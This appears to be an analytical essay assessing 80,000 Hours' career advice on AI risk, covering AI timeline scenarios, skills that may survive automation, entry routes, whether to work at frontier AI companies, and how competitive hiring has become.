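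This is weak support for quitting a job in general. The participants volunteered and were already undecided, so we can learn little from the result about people who have only occasional doubts. The coin randomised the advice to change, and people then decided whether to follow it. Those who changed may have differed from those who stayed in ways that also affected their happiness, so the fair comparison is between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails. The guide also gives no response rate for the follow-up surveys, and people who regretted a change may have been less willing to reply. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because it is over seven times the gain the guide reports for getting married and well above the 1.3 points it associates with depression. Happiness after six months is also not a measure of impact over a career.

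### Planning for several AI timelines

The value of training and exploration depends on how long a person has to benefit from them, and rapid AI progress could shorten that time considerably. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach reaches its limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

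Horizons of three, seven and thirty years can roughly represent these scenarios. The table applies them to the two earlier examples, counting a year of work in the safe job as 1.

| Horizon | Start work now | Train for a year first | Try AI policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2.6 | 2.25 |
| 7 years | 7 | 7.8 | 7.25 |
| 30 years | 30 | 37.7 | 36 |

80,000 Hours recommends estimating a horizon for each scenario and averaging them. If a person gives these three horizons probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, both training and the policy trial beat starting work now, but most of the advantage comes from the 15% chance of a long stall. If they instead give three years a 60% chance and seven years a 40% chance, training barely matches starting work now and the policy trial does worse. Someone who expects short timelines therefore needs to think carefully about the probability of a stall,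 even though it is the scenario they worry about least.

Forecasts have shortened since the interview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones. In its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, even under the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

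Such forecasts can change faster than a career plan. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that AI had outpaced his March 2025 forecasts and that superforecasters had done worse than AI experts.

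Others doubt that the end of useful human work is so close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also distinguishes the arrival of such a system from the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The second date matters more for a career aimed at influencing AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

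Todd recommends aiming for a date somewhat later than the shortest AI timeline, where a person's growing ability best makes up for the falling value of each contribution. The argument for acting as if the shortest timeline were true is that the world would be least prepared in that case, so each person's work could matter most, and those who turned out to be wrong could usually adjust later. Todd answers that many people can do little in so short a time. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

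His figures are guesses, but they show what the decision depends on. If waiting makes a person ten times as effective, and work in the short scenario is worth five times as much, waiting is better only if the opportunity has more than a 50% chance of still existing. The November forecasts lower that chance. They matter most for established professionals, who have less to gain from further training and could contribute now. They matter less for a first-year student, who could do little about AI in 2027 anyway and has more influence over what happens if it arrives later. Mowshowitz likewise rejects plans that would take too long if AI arrives in 2027 and plans with no fallback if it arrives later.

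### Skills that gain value under automation

AI may also change which skills are worth learning. In 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, Todd argues that partial automation often raises the value of the work that remains. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of clerks per American bank branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades before online banking reduced it.

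Something similar could happen to the whole economy, according to a model by the research group Epoch AI. In the model, if AI can do every economically important task by the early 2030s, wages rise tenfold until about 2037 and then collapse. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. The result depends heavily on the last few tasks, which nobody can yet identify with confidence.

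Todd looks for skills that are already valuable and meet at least two of four criteria:

- **Hard to automate:** the work is messy, takes a long time to show results, or requires a person for legal or social reasons.
- **Complementary to AI:** the skill becomes more useful as AI improves, as with directing AI agents, choosing research questions or building data centres.
- **In expandable demand:** people would buy much more of the product if it became cheaper, as with healthcare but not tax returns.
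- **Hard for others to learn:** competitors cannot quickly enter the field and bring wages down.

He uses these criteria to recommend management, operations, policy and communications, along with specialist knowledge of machine learning, AI governance, information security, AI hardware or China. For the same reasons, he doesn't tell most students to become plumbers. Plumbing is hard to automate, but it starts from lower wages than many office jobs and does poorly on his other criteria. Serving in an expensive restaurant may also survive automation, but many people could learn to do it. Electricians who specialise in data centres do better, because the AI industry needs them and training takes time.

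The first criterion is the least secure. Todd's examples of work that is difficult for AI, such as long and open-ended projects, are based on the systems of 2025, and he has since admitted that he underestimated the pace of progress. In 80,000 Hours' interview, he illustrates how quickly a skill could lose its protection. If the share of a job that AI can do grows eightfold each year, it goes from 0.5% to 4% to 32%, and then to nearly everything. Employment figures from the second year, when AI could do only 4% of the job, would give little warning of this.

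The fourth criterion conflicts with his advice to prefer skills that are quick to learn relative to their value. A skill that takes others years to learn will usually take the reader years too, and 80,000 Hours warns that eight years of medical school are now a much riskier investment. The main way to meet both conditions is to build on what one already knows, as an electrician does by moving into data centres.

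## Which AI careers are recommended, and does the advice work?

80,000 Hours recommends four main kinds of work to people who want to reduce AI risk: technical research, policy, operations (running organisations) and communications. Todd described them in his May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the organisation's podcast. He added that there is room for specialists such as lawyers, historians and economists.

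Technical researchers look for ways to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Some study what happens inside a model (interpretability), and others test models for dangerous abilities. The work suits people who program well and have a quantitative background. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their hiring needs. Technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. Most expected people who create new programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, so students who are only now starting to train may find fewer openings.

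People in policy draft rules, advise officials and explain technical matters to politicians. They have to work with opponents and accept partial wins, and MATS's interviewees thought that people learn much of this only inside government. The guide's chapter *Which jobs best advance your career?* lists fellowships, working for a politician, think tanks and government posts as the usual ways in. Another chapter describes Rashida Polk, who joined a technology policy fellowship after eight years as a nurse. Less than two years later she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. Many government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, so some readers can't take this path.

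Operations staff handle finance, hiring, offices and events, and Todd thinks people from business or almost any other field may have the skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 overview of hiring, however, reports that organisations will hire accountants from any background but usually want programme managers who already know the field. Senior operations people are the hardest to find, and a good one may let an organisation take on several more researchers.

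Communicators write, make videos and deal with the press. The guide's example is Romil Depala, a magician who helped create online channels with billions of views and has since brought AI risk nonprofits tens of thousands of extra views on their videos. View counts don't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

Todd now puts more emphasis on AI safety work other than technical research, partly because the list of problems has grown. Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, for example, is mostly a political task. He says it was once easy to think that the field needed only technical researchers. He would still welcome more of them, but organisations tell 80,000 Hours that they are also short of people for other roles, and most training programmes produce researchers.

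The latest evidence on these shortages is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI risk. The leaders had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. For policy jobs, one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Communicators are not on the list, so the case for that path depends more on Todd's judgement. The published results don't give the number of vacancies, and a skill can be hard to find even if only a handful of organisations want it.

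### Getting into the field in months

Todd believes that many people can move into work on AI risk within a few months, even with no background in AI. His route has five parts:

1. Read 11 recommended pieces on AI and take a course from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety.
2. Choose the path that best fits one's existing skills.
3. Ask people at target organisations how those skills might help, and what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate.
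4. Complete a project that shows employers a real piece of work.
5. Apply widely, to fellowships as well as jobs.

The conversations are probably the most useful part, since newcomers can ask employers what they want instead of guessing. The leaders in the 2025 survey also strongly supported the project, and urged applicants to publish what they make. Jeffrey Ding, one of the guide's examples, began by translating Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter that reached 17,000 subscribers. He is now a professor and has testified to the US Senate.

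A few months of preparation are enough mainly for people who already have talent or experience. According to the survey, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach talented or moderately experienced people enough about AI for most roles, but not for technical research. An adviser at 80,000 Hours who promotes a three-month plan warns that some people will first need a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering or working for a member of Congress.

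The guide's main example of a fast start is Daniel Ziegler, who knew how to code and wanted to do technical safety research. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, to ask how best to enter the field, instead of looking for an ordinary software job. After they talked, Ziegler spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 key papers and practised implementing the main algorithms. He could then show employers working code, and OpenAI's safety team hired him as a research engineer. Todd thinks this saved him at least several years.

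Ziegler's method is sensible. He asked someone who knew what the job required, practised that, and produced evidence that he could do it. But the six weeks are a misleading measure of how long the move takes. The guide describes him as fresh out of college, whereas 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast in 2018 as a dropout from a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He also applied when very few people were trying to enter the field.

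Bilal Chughtai's route was slower and is probably more typical. He left a PhD in cosmology after one week, read the guide, took a job that improved his programming, and studied machine learning on the side. A series of fellowships then led to a job in interpretability at Google DeepMind. He later applied for PhDs in machine learning.

These stories show that such moves are possible, but not how often they succeed. If 1,000 people copied Ziegler's six weeks and only 30 found jobs, the guide could still fill a chapter with success stories. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is more careful than most. Its author found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering, but warns that the story might not apply to anyone else.

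### Should safety-minded people work at frontier AI companies?

Whether to work at a frontier AI company is a difficult question, according to the guide. These jobs offer high pay, fast growth and work that requires access to the most advanced models, but they may also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated".

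The advice depends mostly on the role. 80,000 Hours favours safety research, some governance work, the design of safety policies, and information security, which includes protecting models from theft. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, communications, human resources and operations, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. Operations work could therefore fit the advice at a safety nonprofit but go against it at OpenAI.

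80,000 Hours rejects the argument, made by some applicants, that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would take it. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that skilled people are scarce. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit, because colleagues can change a person's views for reasons that have little to do with good arguments, and generous pay makes leaving harder.

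The 2024 revision followed a bad year for OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Several senior safety staff had left, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised. The company had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explained that these events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about jobs at frontier AI companies, but that it still wanted to say why some people should take them.

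In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Conor Barnes, who managed the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to roles directly concerned with safety or security. Barnes argued that such roles are useful even at a reckless company, because the world is safer if nobody steals its models. This is a good argument for security jobs but a weaker one for safety research, which depends on the company giving researchers resources and acting on what they find.

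The dispute has since widened to Anthropic, which many safety-minded people had considered the more responsible employer. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed his warning. Two days later, Benton (2026) explained his move to METR, the independent evaluator, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, whatever its intentions.

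In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, does not condemn those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their work does too little to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making its next model easier to ship. He writes from experience, because for years he avoided facing the possibility that his own research could do harm. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He writes that groups like it lack people.

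One argument for staying at an AI company is that some work can only be done there. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points to research that needs special access to the newest models, such as testing them against specific threats. MATS's interviewees also distinguished safety research from building safety measures into products, which nobody outside the companies can study. Another argument is that if everyone who worries about the risks leaves, the remaining staff will be less likely to notice a problem or object to it.

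Bengio's appeal is therefore most convincing for people who could do similar work elsewhere. METR had about 30 promising projects in May and enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so an experienced evaluator would be useful there. The appeal is less convincing for someone who guards a company's models against theft. 80,000 Hours' advice already allows for this difference, but it relies on an assessment of the companies made mostly in 2024, before the recent departures. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

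### Do people achieve more because of the advice?

Estimating impact from readers' reports of changed careers requires judging what each person would otherwise have done and how much better the new career is.

For several years, 80,000 Hours counted "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". A change qualified if the person said that 80,000 Hours had caused it and expected to do more good as a result. Staff scored each change on a scale that rose in factors of ten from 0.1. One change scored at 100 counted as much as a thousand scored at 0.1, so the total depended heavily on how staff judged a few people. The organisation later dropped this measure.

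Dividing the credit is also difficult. Chughtai read the guide, but he also needed a programming job, several fellowships and an employer willing to hire him. Crediting the guide and each fellowship with his whole career would count his work several times.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future. Respondents credited 80,000 Hours as one of the organisations that had helped them most in reaching that position. This is better evidence than the testimonials on its own website, though Open Philanthropy was also 80,000 Hours' main funder. The survey also left out people who had followed the advice and failed to find such work.

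Fellowships, which 80,000 Hours recommends as a way into the field, have a similar problem. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. But MATS selects able and determined people, many of whom might have done this work anyway. A fairer test would compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the summer 2026 round, shows that such a comparison is feasible. Of about 600 applicants who reached the last stage, roughly 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. Following both groups for a few years would show much more about what the fellowship adds. 80,000 Hours could do the same with its advice calls, since it receives more applications for them than it can accept.

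### How hard is it to get hired?

In 2019 an anonymous applicant described applying for 20 positions in the effective altruism movement within a year and receiving no offers. Many others recognised the experience. They had heard that the movement was short of talented people and assumed this meant it would have a job for them.

A mathematics graduate who had volunteered in the movement since 2012 later gave a more detailed account of how this could go wrong. She neglected her grades and built few skills because she assumed that an effective altruist organisation would employ her. In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs, all at such organisations, and reached the last stage four times. The closest she came was a three-month trial, which fell through because the employer could not arrange a visa. She started her first proper job, as a data analyst in the British civil service, almost three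 years after graduating, and was promoted within a year. In hindsight she thought she had applied for far too few jobs and had treated each rejection as a judgement of her ability. She also noticed that 80,000 Hours' written advice to keep options open and have a backup plan had been better than the version she had heard from other people.

Competition has since increased. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. If each application had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who sent 20 would have a 46% chance of at least one offer. The real figure is lower for most people, because programmes often reject an applicant for the same reasons.

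Applying also takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) gives a first-hand account of an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours, including a coding assessment and a work test. Reusing answers makes later applications quicker, and Pivotal has shortened its main form to under an hour. Low acceptance rates are not a reason for everyone to give up. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes, also first-hand, winning a place with OpenAI's safety team in 2026 with no machine learning experience on the CV.

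AI safety organisations can be short of staff and still reject nearly all applicants. MATS's interviewees explained that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire only people who need little help. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they know. The overview of hiring describes a similar pattern in operations, where jobs attract hundreds of applicants but almost none meet employers' expectations.

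Someone who fills a senior post that would otherwise stay empty adds nearly everything they achieve there. A fellow who narrowly beats dozens of similar applicants adds much less, because the next applicant would have done almost as well. Experienced managers therefore have more reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice than the ambitious students who have traditionally read it.

### Deference and crowding

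The mathematics graduate thought her underlying mistake was deferring to others. She had come to believe that the movement did not trust her judgement, and she gave up political work because she thought others considered it unimportant. Readers of her account disagreed about how much blame 80,000 Hours deserved. One argued that even a distorted version of its advice was better than the guidance most graduates get, which comes only from companies trying to recruit them. Another replied that people who seek out 80,000 Hours already want to do good, and might have gone into policy or research without it.

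80,000 Hours tells readers not to take its word and says it is probably wrong in many ways. This is honest, but hiring in the field discourages independent judgement. Many employers want applicants who already understand their view of AI risk, and newcomers learn it from the same reading lists, courses and events. An applicant who disagrees thoughtfully with an employer may still be hired, but one who thinks the whole framework is mistaken is unlikely to be.

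A single popular adviser can also send too many people in the same direction. According to the overview of hiring, research fellowships are likely to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers counted in 2025, although that count was probably low and some people complete more than one fellowship. The move towards operations and policy is partly a response to this, and could create the same problem in those fields. 80,000 Hours sent the results of its survey of 38 leaders to a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers. If one subscriber in a thousand set out to become a chief of staff, there would be about 500 candidates for perhaps a few dozen jobs.

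The organisation's best protection against crowding is its advice on personal fit, which should lead people with different strengths to different jobs. Employers could help by recruiting from other fields. One commenter pointed out that the environmental, labour and civil rights movements have employed fieldbuilders (people who recruit and organise others) for decades, in response to the overview's claim that there were almost no experienced ones outside the AI safety community.
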